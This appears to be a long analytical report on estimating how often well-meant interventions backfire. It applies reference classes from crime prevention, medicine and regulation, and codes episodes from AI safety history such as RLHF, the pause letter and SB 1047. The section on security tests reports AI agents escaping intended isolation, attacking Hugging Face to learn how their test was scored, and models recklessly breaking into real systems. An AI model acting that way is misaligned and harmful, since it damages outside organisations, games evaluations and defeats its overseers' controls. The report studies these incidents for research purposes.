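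*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can minimise the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A funder with thousands of grants could compare its predictions with outcomes among rural, small and literacy grants and correct them for any group where they were off, but a foundation with one fifty-year campaign could not.

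### The outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, 1993) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in the forecast. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast based on the details of a plan the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view.

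Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but similar enough to be relevant, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl reported average cost overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A railway tunnel could belong to either of the first two classes, but both imply adding at least a third to the budget. The choice of class matters only if the candidate classes would lead to different decisions.

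Sign errors are harder to handle this way. A finished railway's cost overrun can be calculated from its budget and final bill, but identifying a sign error also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

### Medical treatments

For social programmes, the foundation could use the rates from crime prevention, where 3.8% of studies found significant harm and about 19% of effects were harmful after the rough correction for chance. But most of the programmes studied work on individuals, and researchers seldom follow participants for more than a year.

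Medicine has a better sampling frame. Djulbegovic and colleagues used four complete cohorts of trials, published and unpublished, and found that slightly less than half of new treatments did worse than established ones. On average, the new treatments improved survival by about 5%, and their success rate had not changed in half a century. Most of the trials were of cancer treatments, and the sample is less than 1% of all randomised trials.

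A treatment that does slightly worse in one trial may not really be worse. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, counted significant results among 85 comparisons from a British programme that publishes every trial it funds, and compared them with results from 654 comparisons in American cancer trials. The new treatment was significantly worse in 5% of the British comparisons and 7% of the American ones, and significantly better in 19% and 27%, respectively.

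Applying the crime prevention correction to these counts gives a harm rate of about 30% for both collections. This is only an illustration, since the correction assumes a bell curve and the British figure depends on just four harmful comparisons. The rate in medicine is therefore about 5%, 30% or nearly 50%, depending on whether one counts significant harms, estimated true harms or every new treatment that came out behind.

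Results also vary by funder. In an earlier analysis of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, 74% of company-sponsored trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 56% of trials sponsored by governments or non-profit organisations. Publication bias may explain part of that gap.

The requirement that doctors be unsure which treatment is better also pushes the rate towards one half. Dent and Raftery cite a finding that most members of an ethics board would approve a trial if the new treatment had a 40–60% chance of success. The foundation has no such requirement and would run its campaign because it expects a benefit, which should make harm less likely than in a trial. But the campaign hasn't passed anything like the laboratory and early patient tests that most new drugs pass before such a trial.

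### Regulations

Government rules work more like the campaign, because both change what companies do with a technology. The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* compares forecasts with later evidence for 47 American rules from 1975 to 1996, including pesticide bans and car safety standards. The ratio of benefits to costs was lower than forecast for 22 rules (47%), higher for 14, and within 25% of the forecast for 11.

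Most of these forecast errors are probably not sign errors. The benefit-cost ratio of a rule requiring a third brake light on cars was a sixteenth of the forecast, but the light was still very cost-effective. A rule does more harm than good only if the shortfall is larger than the margin in the original forecast.

Suppose agencies had forecast $3 of benefits for every $1 of costs for each of the 47 rules. A rule would then be a sign error if its true benefit-cost ratio was less than a third of the forecast. Eight rules fell that far short, assuming costs were as forecast wherever nobody checked them. Three of the eight had no measurable benefits, and the other five fell short of the forecast by a factor of 5 or more. For another seven rules, the forecast ratio was too high by an unstated amount. The sign-error rate would be between 17% (8 of 47) and 32% (15 of 47).

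The 47 rules are not a random sample. They were among the few that anyone had studied afterwards, out of more than 1,100 major rules that the Office of Management and Budget had reviewed since 1980. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that forecast costs were too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for 6. They add that agencies often overestimated costs because they overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove, so the benefit estimates may be too high as well. When both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the estimated net benefit is more likely to have the right sign.

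The estimate of what would have happened without the intervention can also be wrong. In 2000 the US workplace safety agency issued a rule that it expected to reduce muscle and joint injuries from 647,344 to 517,344 in ten years. Congress cancelled the rule in 2001, but injuries still fell to 435,180 by 2003. The Office of Management and Budget called this strong evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive. The drop shows only that the agency was wrong about what would happen without the rule, since injuries might have fallen even further with it.

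### Movements that tried to shape a technology

The closest class in both mechanism and horizon is movements that tried to shape a technology, such as the campaign against nuclear power. Nobody has compiled a list of such movements without regard to how they turned out, so the class has no known rate of sign error. Many of the movements would also be hard to code as helpful or harmful. Whether the anti-nuclear campaign did harm, for instance, depends on how many reactors countries would have built without it and how much coal those reactors would have replaced.

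| Class | What the rate counts | Horizon | Rate | Main difference from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention programmes | Worse than controls on crime | Usually a year or less | 3.8% significant; about 19% corrected | Acts on individuals |
| New medical treatments | Worse than the established treatment | Length of a trial | 5–7% significant; about 30% corrected | Doctors were unsure beforehand |
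| Federal rules | Costs exceed benefits | Several years or more | 17–32%, if forecasts were 3 to 1 | Leaves out indirect costs |
| Technology movements | Harm by a chosen standard | Decades | Unknown | Few cases, many unresolved |

Some people hope that understanding this last class better would reduce cluelessness. In the *AMA*, a questioner described the AI researcher Richard Ngo as believing, roughly, that people are clueless because they have not yet developed the relevant theory. The questioner asked DiGiovanni whether people would still be clueless about building a movement for AI safety if they had a good theory of the right reference class, such as "movements trying to shape transformative technologies".

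DiGiovanni suspected that they would. He agreed that the lack of a theory is most of the problem, and that a theory could help in principle even though nobody can observe the value of the far future. But he saw two ways to establish one and thought both were very hard.

One way is to test the theory on near-term outcomes. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect that a theory that is accurate over years would be precise enough for the far future, even if AI greatly improved forecasts over years. The other way is to argue that the theory captures enough of the relevant considerations in enough detail. It would have to compress an enormously complex web of causes and still be simple enough to use, so an equation that describes everything in principle but that nobody can solve would not count. DiGiovanni finds the question hard to answer because he cannot picture what such a theory would look like,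 and he leaves open whether advanced AI might find one.

The small number of movements supports his doubts. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether a movement had government support or opposed the technology outright, sort movements into 32 types. With 30 movements to study, there would be less than one per type on average. A theory would therefore have to rest mainly on reasoning about mechanisms, which DiGiovanni thinks is too complex.

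His answer concerns total consequences, but the foundation can still roughly estimate a rate for a narrower standard, such as deaths within fifty years, by combining the rate among the few movements it can code with the rate in a larger class.

### Pooling a broad class with a few close cases

Suppose a broad class has a sign-error rate of 10%, and the foundation codes six closely similar movements, two of which did harm. Two out of six is 33%, but six cases are too few to rely on. The foundation could instead give the broad class the weight of some number of extra cases, say 20, of which 2 would be harmful. Adding the six close cases gives 4 harmful cases out of 26, or 15%.

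In general, if the broad class has rate *p* and weight *w*, and *k* of *n* close cases were harmful, the pooled rate is

(*wp* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

The pooled rate is still uncertain. If we model it with a beta distribution, as is usual for this calculation, the 95% range is about 5% to 31%.

The weight should reflect how far the rates of narrower classes are likely to differ from the broad class's rate, not the number of cases in the broad class. A class of 645 cases may have a very precise rate, but if the foundation gave it a weight of 645, six close cases would barely move the estimate from 10%. In the same model, the standard deviation of the narrower classes' rates is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*w* + 1)).

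| Weight of the broad class | Implied spread of narrower rates around 10% | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percentage points | 33% |
| 5 | 12 points | 23% |
| 20 | 7 points | 15% |
| 50 | 4 points | 13% |
| 200 | 2 points | 11% |

Someone who chooses a weight of 200 is therefore assuming that nearly every kind of project in the broad class has a rate close to 10%. A researcher can sometimes check this assumption. Among Welsh and Rocque's 15 types of crime prevention programme, rates of significant harm ran from 0% to 29%, although chance explains part of that range. This spread indicates only how far a new type of crime programme might differ from the others. A technology campaign may differ more, and because the data don't show how much more, the researcher has to judge how similar it is to the crime programmes.

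Pooling also does not remove bias from the broad class's rate. If that rate is 10% based on one-year trials, but the true rate at fifty years is 25%, the pooled rate should be 27%, not 15%. Any correction for the horizon therefore has to come before pooling.

Unresolved cases widen the range of the pooled rate. If the foundation had found ten close movements, two harmful, four beneficial and four unresolved, the pooled rate would lie between 13% and 27%.

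### Choosing classes before seeing their rates

There are so many reference classes that a foundation choosing among them after seeing their rates can justify almost any rate. It should name several classes and their weights in advance, and say whether it will count only significant harms or use corrected rates.

It should then report the range. When each class in turn is given a weight of 20 and combined with the two harmful movements out of six, the corrected rates for crime prevention, medicine and regulation give pooled rates of 21% to 32%. The rates of significant harm in crime prevention and medicine give only 11% to 13%. These lower figures miss harms that the trials were too small to detect, and averaging all the figures would hide that.

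Classes that match the project in horizon and mechanism deserve more weight, so for the campaign, regulation deserves more than medicine. Here the weights make little difference because the corrected rates are similar. With the midpoint of the regulation range, the combined estimate is about 26% whether regulation has a weight of 20 and the other two have 5 each, or the reverse.

None of the three classes matches the fifty-year horizon, so the foundation would probably learn more by coding additional movements than by adjusting these weights. If the foundation coded twelve more movements and found that a third of them had done harm, the estimate in the first pooling example would rise from 15% to 21%.

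## Coding episodes from the history of AI safety

The history of AI safety work (research, grants and campaigning meant to stop AI systems from causing great harm) is a closer reference class than crime prevention or medicine for someone deciding whether to fund such work. The field's critics, and some of its members, think parts of that history made matters worse.

A coder needs at least two lines for each episode. One covers a near-term outcome observable by the end of 2026, such as whether a pause took place. The other covers the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, which the people involved mostly wanted to reduce. Nobody has measured that probability, with or without any of the interventions below.

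### Three companies founded by worried people

People who feared AI helped start three of the companies that now lead its development. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control advanced AI alone. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) calls the founding of these companies the most infamous case of safety activity contributing to faster AI progress.

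The founders' defence is that somebody was going to build powerful AI, so it was better for people who worried about it to be among the leaders. All three companies employ safety researchers and publish their work, and a field led only by companies without such founders would probably have produced less safety research.

The charge against the leading AI companies is that each new one gave the others a rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow development, because no lab could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals.

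That is a bad outcome by the charter's standard, but it is a sign error only if the race would have been slower or safer without these companies. Google and Meta had large AI teams in 2015, and Chinese companies were building theirs. A coder can reasonably guess that the race came earlier than it otherwise would have. Nobody knows by how many years, or whether the extra time would have gone into safety research.

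### A board seat at OpenAI

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another board member, oversaw OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy published its reasons, which makes its prior judgement unusually easy to recover. It thought money for OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but the case for the grant depended on having a say in how OpenAI approached safety. It also listed the questions it would later ask, including whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

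In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had looked through messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had kept safety on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. The participant thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got going without OpenPhil's grant, probably by raising money before 2019 or getting more from its first funders.

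Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those odds, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success, and an extra $30 million raises it to 73%. A laboratory with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed with or without the extra money. OpenAI's original funders had spoken of up to $1 billion, but it is also unknown whether OpenAI could have drawn on all of it.

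The endorsement may also have mattered more than the money. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), published within weeks of the announcement, argued that the deal's benefit to OpenAI was social backing as a safety venture. If that backing persuaded talented people who cared about safety to work there, it could have improved OpenAI's safety work, sped up its other research, or both.

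The end date matters here too. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023, a board that included Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Moving the end date from 2022 to 2024 might therefore change the coding from some influence over OpenAI to a failed attempt to use it.

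### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one in each. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Christiano hoped it would be a step towards training AI on tasks that people cannot judge without help.

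The method clearly achieved its near-term aim. In 2022 an OpenAI team led by Long Ouyang reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, about 85% of the time. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same method.

ChatGPT's success is also the basis of the case against RLHF. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a competition between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and credited most of this to RLHF.

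Christiano stood by the work, arguing that RLHF was not very important commercially because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. Ouyang's team had tested something close to this. People preferred the model trained on examples to plain GPT-3, but liked the one trained on feedback better still, so both sides can find support in the result. Another participant in the same discussion thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good regardless of what the safety researchers did.

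Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether someone else would have produced the same result at the same time. If the chance of that was 80%, the critic's $10 billion falls to an expected $2 billion, and if it was 20%, to $8 billion. The coder must also decide whether faster progress was harmful. Christiano argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated what models could do, and the change would have been more abrupt when they found out.

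A newer criticism, which does not depend on ChatGPT, appears in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. It holds that companies will not release a model while it has problems that executives can easily see, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the ones that executives overlook. RLHF helps to fix one of the easily seen problems, chatbots that insult their users.

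### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The comparator is publishing everything in February.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. That could mean the caution worked or there was little to be cautious about. The second explanation is more likely for the final stage of the release, because two computer scientists had already published a replica of the full model that August, and readers in a study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's.

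Supporters valued the precedent more than the nine-month delay itself. OpenAI had shown that a laboratory could treat publication as a decision about safety, and others later released models in stages or kept them behind paid services. Critics said that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity, shut out academic researchers, and made later warnings easier to dismiss. If the precedent spread, its effect on risk could be much larger than any effect the delay had on misuse in 2019, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models private.

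### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counts more than 30,000 signatures. No laboratory paused, and six months later the institute said that the race between AI companies had intensified.

The pause letter failed, but it was not a sign error on its own terms, since no pause would have happened without it either. Any harm or benefit has to come from its side effects. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and noted that voters had grown more worried, the White House had obtained safety commitments from companies, and foreign regulators were hurrying to finish their rules. Much of this could have happened anyway, since ChatGPT had come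 out four months before the letter, GPT-4 came out the same month, and the European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021.

The investor Reid Hoffman (not the Hoffman who criticised the grant) told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed. Three years later, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that humanity had survived and unemployment was low. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it does not show whether the letter did harm.

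Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, told Axios six months after its publication that a British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. A coder should therefore take the aim from the letter itself rather than from later statements. The same applies to Britain's Eugenics Society, whose members changed their argument for sterilisation after their bill failed.

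A successful pause might also have backfired. Computer chips would have kept improving during the pause, so laboratories could have made a sudden leap when it ended. The laboratories most willing to stop would have lost ground to the others. Supporters reply that six months would have given safety researchers and governments time to prepare. Since there was no pause, the letter provides no evidence about who is right.

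### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have required companies training the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

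SB 1047 failed, but it may have prepared the way for SB 53, or it may have turned much of the technology industry against regulation. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped launch a political fund of over $100 million to fight strict AI laws. People who hold the second view would have started with a modest bill like SB 53 and might have passed it a year sooner. It is unclear under either view what the industry would have done without SB 1047, since companies facing new rules usually lobby.

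SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and several large companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Its direct effect so far, whether positive or negative, may therefore be small.

### Security tests that reached real systems

To judge how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, AI companies test whether it can break into computer systems. In 2026, some of these tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to help prevent.

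METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an episode at OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems working through tasks on their own) had contacted each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, mainly to learn how their test was scored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know this was happening.

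In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models entered real systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Unlike most episodes in this history, these incidents have a known denominator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The rate also depends on the unit, as it did for the bypass operation. If the unit is a testing programme instead of a run, one company's programme caused harm, and a single outside partner had built all four faulty tests.

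In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but this was partly luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript.

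The attacks harmed outside organisations, which would have been better off if the tests had been run in a sealed environment or not at all. The effect on the risk of catastrophe is much less clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, called the OpenAI incident a major warning shot and doubted that people would get another as clear. If companies and governments act on it, the benefit could far outweigh the damage to one website. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour it found, which its earlier pre-release checks had not detected.

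Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The agreement followed the incidents, but they did not necessarily cause it, since Axios attributed the growing support for a slowdown that summer to leaps in what AI could do.

The evidence also comes largely from interested parties. Anthropic assessed its own models, although it has agreed to an investigation by METR. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and the investigators say they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting them in. They stand by their conclusions and say any important removals are noted in the report.

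### The coding sheet

| Episode and near outcome | Comparator | Horizon | Code | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of three companies: safety research at leading companies | Others lead the field | 5–16 years | Benefit | Low |
| Grant to OpenAI: its decisions on safety | No grant and no board seat | 9 years | Unresolved | None in either sign |
| RLHF: how well models do what users want | Models without it | 5 years | Benefit | High |
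| GPT-2: misuse of the model | Full release at once | 9 months | Unresolved, probably no effect | Low |
| Pause letter: a pause in training | No letter | 9 months | No effect | High |
| SB 1047: safety rules in force | A modest bill first | 2 years | Unresolved | None in either sign |
| Security tests: damage to outside organisations | Sealed tests, or none | Under a year | Harm | High |

One of the seven near-term outcomes is a harm and three are unresolved, so the sign-error rate lies between 14% and 57%. For the risk of catastrophe, all seven are unresolved, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The near-term rate can't substitute for the rate for catastrophic risk. RLHF's critics, for example, think it did harm because it succeeded at its immediate task.

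The only harm recorded is also the quickest and easiest to trace. If one of the three companies had made a catastrophe slightly more likely, no investigator could have counted that added risk.

### Schmied's list of channels

Schmied's June 2026 list sets out eight ways in which AI safety work could do harm overall:

- Regulation or research could worsen conflict between great powers, or leave power in too few or too many hands.
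- Activists could turn people against the cause.
- Preventing a takeover by AI could make a takeover by a group of humans more likely, which might be worse.
- Efforts to control AI systems could make them hostile.
- AI systems may have interests that matter morally, which safety work could harm.
- Weak safety work could provide false reassurance.
- The field's integrity could suffer as it grows and becomes more professional.
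- Safety work could speed up AI, directly or by drawing in talent and money.

These eight channels are only possibilities, so their number does not imply a high rate of harm. Critics have alleged the eighth channel for the companies, the grant and RLHF; the second for the pause letter and SB 1047; and the sixth for RLHF and the grant. The third, fourth and fifth mostly concern AI systems more powerful than those of the past decade, and none of the seven episodes tests them. A favourable record to date would therefore be weak evidence that these harms will not occur.

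The list also depends on the standard used to judge outcomes. A reader suggested adding the chance that AI turns out to be safe and useful, in which case safety work will have delayed its benefits. Schmied replied that such delays are unimportant from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the far future. Someone who counts deaths over the next thirty years could disagree, because people die while a cure is delayed.

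Schmied guesses there is a 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, and adds that a little new evidence could easily change this estimate. The estimate is about the field's total effect, so the other 40% is not a sign-error rate. If nine projects each did 1 unit of good and a tenth project did 12 units of harm, the field would be net negative with a sign-error rate of only 10%. When a few episodes are much larger than the rest, the total depends mostly on them.

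### Seven cases or fewer

The effects of the companies, the grant and RLHF on risk all depend heavily on whether OpenAI's rise made AI more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, so they are not three independent tests. Suppose a coder thinks there is a 40% chance that it did, and so a 40% chance that each intervention was harmful. If the three verdicts were independent, the chance that all three were harmful would be 6.4%. If that one question settles all three, the chance is 40%. The expected number of harmful interventions is 1.2 either way, but the coder learns much less from these cases than from three independent ones.

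The same few people also appear repeatedly. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano developed RLHF, and both Amodeis went on to found Anthropic. If these people shared a mistaken belief, it could have affected several episodes at once.

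The choice of episodes adds a bias. These seven are well known because people argue about them, and people argue most about decisions that might have gone badly wrong. In the same year as the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for a small research institute, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*. The grant renewed support first given in 2016 despite strong reservations about the institute's research. It also has a written prior judgement, but most people would not list it as a famous episode.

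### A better sample

One improvement would be to code every AI grant that Open Philanthropy made in a fixed range of years. If outcomes are assessed at the end of 2026, a five-year horizon limits the sample to grants made by the end of 2021. This would include ordinary grants as well as notorious ones, and the public record often gives a date, an amount and a reason. The reasons are uneven, however. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the OpenAI grant largely because of its size and unusual structure, so coders would need internal documents for ordinary grants.

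The coders should be people who already disagree about AI progress, such as two who think faster progress is dangerous and two who welcome it. Each would first read only the documents from before the grant and write down the aim, the comparator and what would count as harm. They would then learn what happened and code it independently.

Suppose four coders rate 100 grants. They all call 8 harmful and 62 not harmful, and they disagree about the other 30. The rate of harmful grants is then between 8% and 38%. If the disagreements reflect the coders' views on faster AI progress, more research into the grants would not settle them, but a better estimate of the effects of faster progress might settle many at once.

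The team should also report the sign-error rate both per grant and weighted by dollars. By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so the dollar-weighted rate would depend mostly on how that one grant is coded.

A sample of a funder's grants would still leave out decisions such as the staged release of GPT-2 or the drafting of SB 1047. To cover those, coders could take every model that a company announced in a given period, or every AI bill introduced in one legislature, including those that died in committee unnoticed.

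## Putting a sign-error rate into the expected value of AI safety work

A funder who has estimated a sign-error rate for AI safety projects still has to decide whether to pay for one. Suppose a project does harm with probability *p*. Let *B* be the average benefit when it helps and *H* the average harm when it does harm, both compared with doing nothing and in the same units. The project's expected value is

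(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*.

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability,

*B* / (*B* + *H*).

A project loses value on average if its chance of harm, *p*, exceeds the break-even probability. If *p* is 45% and the benefit *B* is 100, the expected value is +10 when the harm *H* is 100 and −12.5 when *H* is 150, because the greater harm lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 40%.

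| Average harm, if the average benefit is 100 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 150 | 40% |
| 400 | 20% |
| 900 | 10% |

At the pooled sign-error rates of 21% to 32% from crime prevention, medicine and regulation, a project would have positive expected value if backfiring would do twice as much harm as success would do good, but not if it would do five times as much.

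Rare disasters can dominate *H*. If nine harmful projects in ten do 50 units of harm and the tenth does 2,000, the average harm is 245 and the break-even probability is 29%. A funder who has seen ten harmful projects has a 35% chance of having seen no disaster, and would then estimate *H* at 50.

For AI safety, *B* and *H* are even harder to estimate than *p*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, the chance each month that it happens if it hasn't already. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the probability of catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3%. If a project changes the hazard by a tenth for that year, the probability falls to 10.2% or rises to 12.4%, depending on the direction of the change, so *B* and *H* are both about 1.1 percentage points. But the tenth is a guess, because nobody has measured how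 much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

### Common mistakes

One mistake is to count the downsides twice. Suppose a forecaster values a project at +10 by weighing a 55% chance of +100 against a 45% chance of −100. That estimate already includes the risk of backfire. A cautious funder who then uses +10 as *B*, with *p* at 45% and *H* at 100, gets −39.5 and rejects a good project.

Published estimates often leave it unclear which downsides they include. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They consider their numbers reasonable even after allowing for possibilities they haven't thought of, so reducing the figure for unknown possibilities may count them twice. But the figure is a chance of averting a catastrophe, so if the same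 spending had a 0.6 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the net figure would be 0.4 in 100,000.

Another mistake is to treat null results as harms. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to help and 40% likely to be "neutral or harmful". Wiblin later said that almost all such work will probably turn out not to matter. A project with a 90% chance of doing nothing, a 6% chance of gaining 100 and a 4% chance of losing 100 is worth +2 before costs, but it would fail a test that groups neutral results with harmful ones. Here, *p* should be the chance of harm *if* the project makes a difference, which is 40%, and the formula's result should be multiplied by the 10% chance that it does.

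Some people also apply a short-run rate to a long-run claim. Wiblin thought 60/40 odds of doing good rather than harm were realistic for some safety work judged over the next 20 to 50 years, and 51/49 more realistic over a billion years. If benefits and harms are the same size, the project is worth 20% of *B* at 60/40 and 2% of *B* at 51/49. Combining the 60/40 odds with the billion-year stakes therefore overstates the value tenfold.

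Doing nothing can also be a sign error. If a project is certain to make a difference and has a 20% chance of being worse than doing nothing, then doing nothing has an 80% chance of being worse than the project. A foundation that rejects every such project still makes errors, but its records don't include them.

Some people prefer inaction because they dislike gambles with unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill reply that altruists with this aversion should apply it to how the world turns out, not to the difference they make. The world's prospects are already very unclear, with published estimates of near-term extinction risk ranging from about 1% to 50%, and refusing to fund safety work doesn't make them clearer.

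### Noticing harm and stopping

The break-even probability rises if the people running a project can notice that it is doing harm and stop. If they do so with probability *d*, after a fraction *f* of the harm has happened, the average harm falls from *H* to *H* × (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)). For example, if they stop 60% of harmful projects after a fifth of the harm has happened, an *H* of 150 falls to 78. With *p* at 45% and *B* at 100, the expected value rises from −12.5 to +19.9.

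They will also stop some helpful projects by mistake. If they end a tenth of the helpful projects at the same stage, *B* falls to 92 and the expected value to +15.5. Monitoring is still clearly worthwhile in this example.

Being able to stop an intervention helps much less when its harm is slow or permanent. A company can stop a faulty security test, but nobody could now withdraw RLHF, and it is too late to stop a catastrophe that has already happened. Karnofsky doubts that keeping options open works in policy at all. A company that preserves an option decides later how to use it, but a campaigner who gives a government a new power doesn't know who will be in office or what they will want.

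### Sign errors shared across a portfolio

A funder might reduce the risk by supporting many projects. Suppose 100 projects each have a 55% chance of gaining 1 and a 45% chance of losing 1. The expected total is +10. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that the total is negative is about 13%, compared with 45% for a single project.

However, AI safety projects often depend on the same disputed question. *Quotes* collects remarks on one such question, whether to worry more about losing control of AI or about a few people using it to seize power. Many policies that reduce one danger increase the other. Wiblin says equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two.

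Suppose there is a 60% chance that loss of control is the greater danger. If it is, each of the 100 projects has a 75% chance of helping, and if it isn't, each has a 25% chance. Each project still has a 55% chance of helping overall, and the expected total is still +10. But the total will almost certainly be positive if loss of control is the greater danger and negative if it isn't, so the chance of doing harm overall is 40%, only five percentage points lower than with a single project.

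Funding more projects of the same kind would not make a large loss less likely. The funder could reduce that risk by backing some projects that guard against the concentration of power, whose signs depend on the question in the opposite way. This might also reduce the expected gain, since the funder thinks loss of control is probably the greater danger.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would be only 51% likely to improve matters. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because errors partly cancel as the number of projects grows. They cancel more slowly when more of the errors are shared. If projects were independent and each 51% likely to help, about 10,000 of them would bring the chance of a negative total down to 2%.

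### Research that narrows the range

Suppose a funder thinks a project's chance of harm is equally likely to be 30% or 60%, and that *B* is 100 and *H* is 150. The project is worth +25 in the first case and −50 in the second, so on average it is worth −12.5 and the funder should decline. If a study could show which case is true, the funder would go ahead only in the first. The expected value of that policy is half of 25, so the study is worth buying at any price below 12.5.

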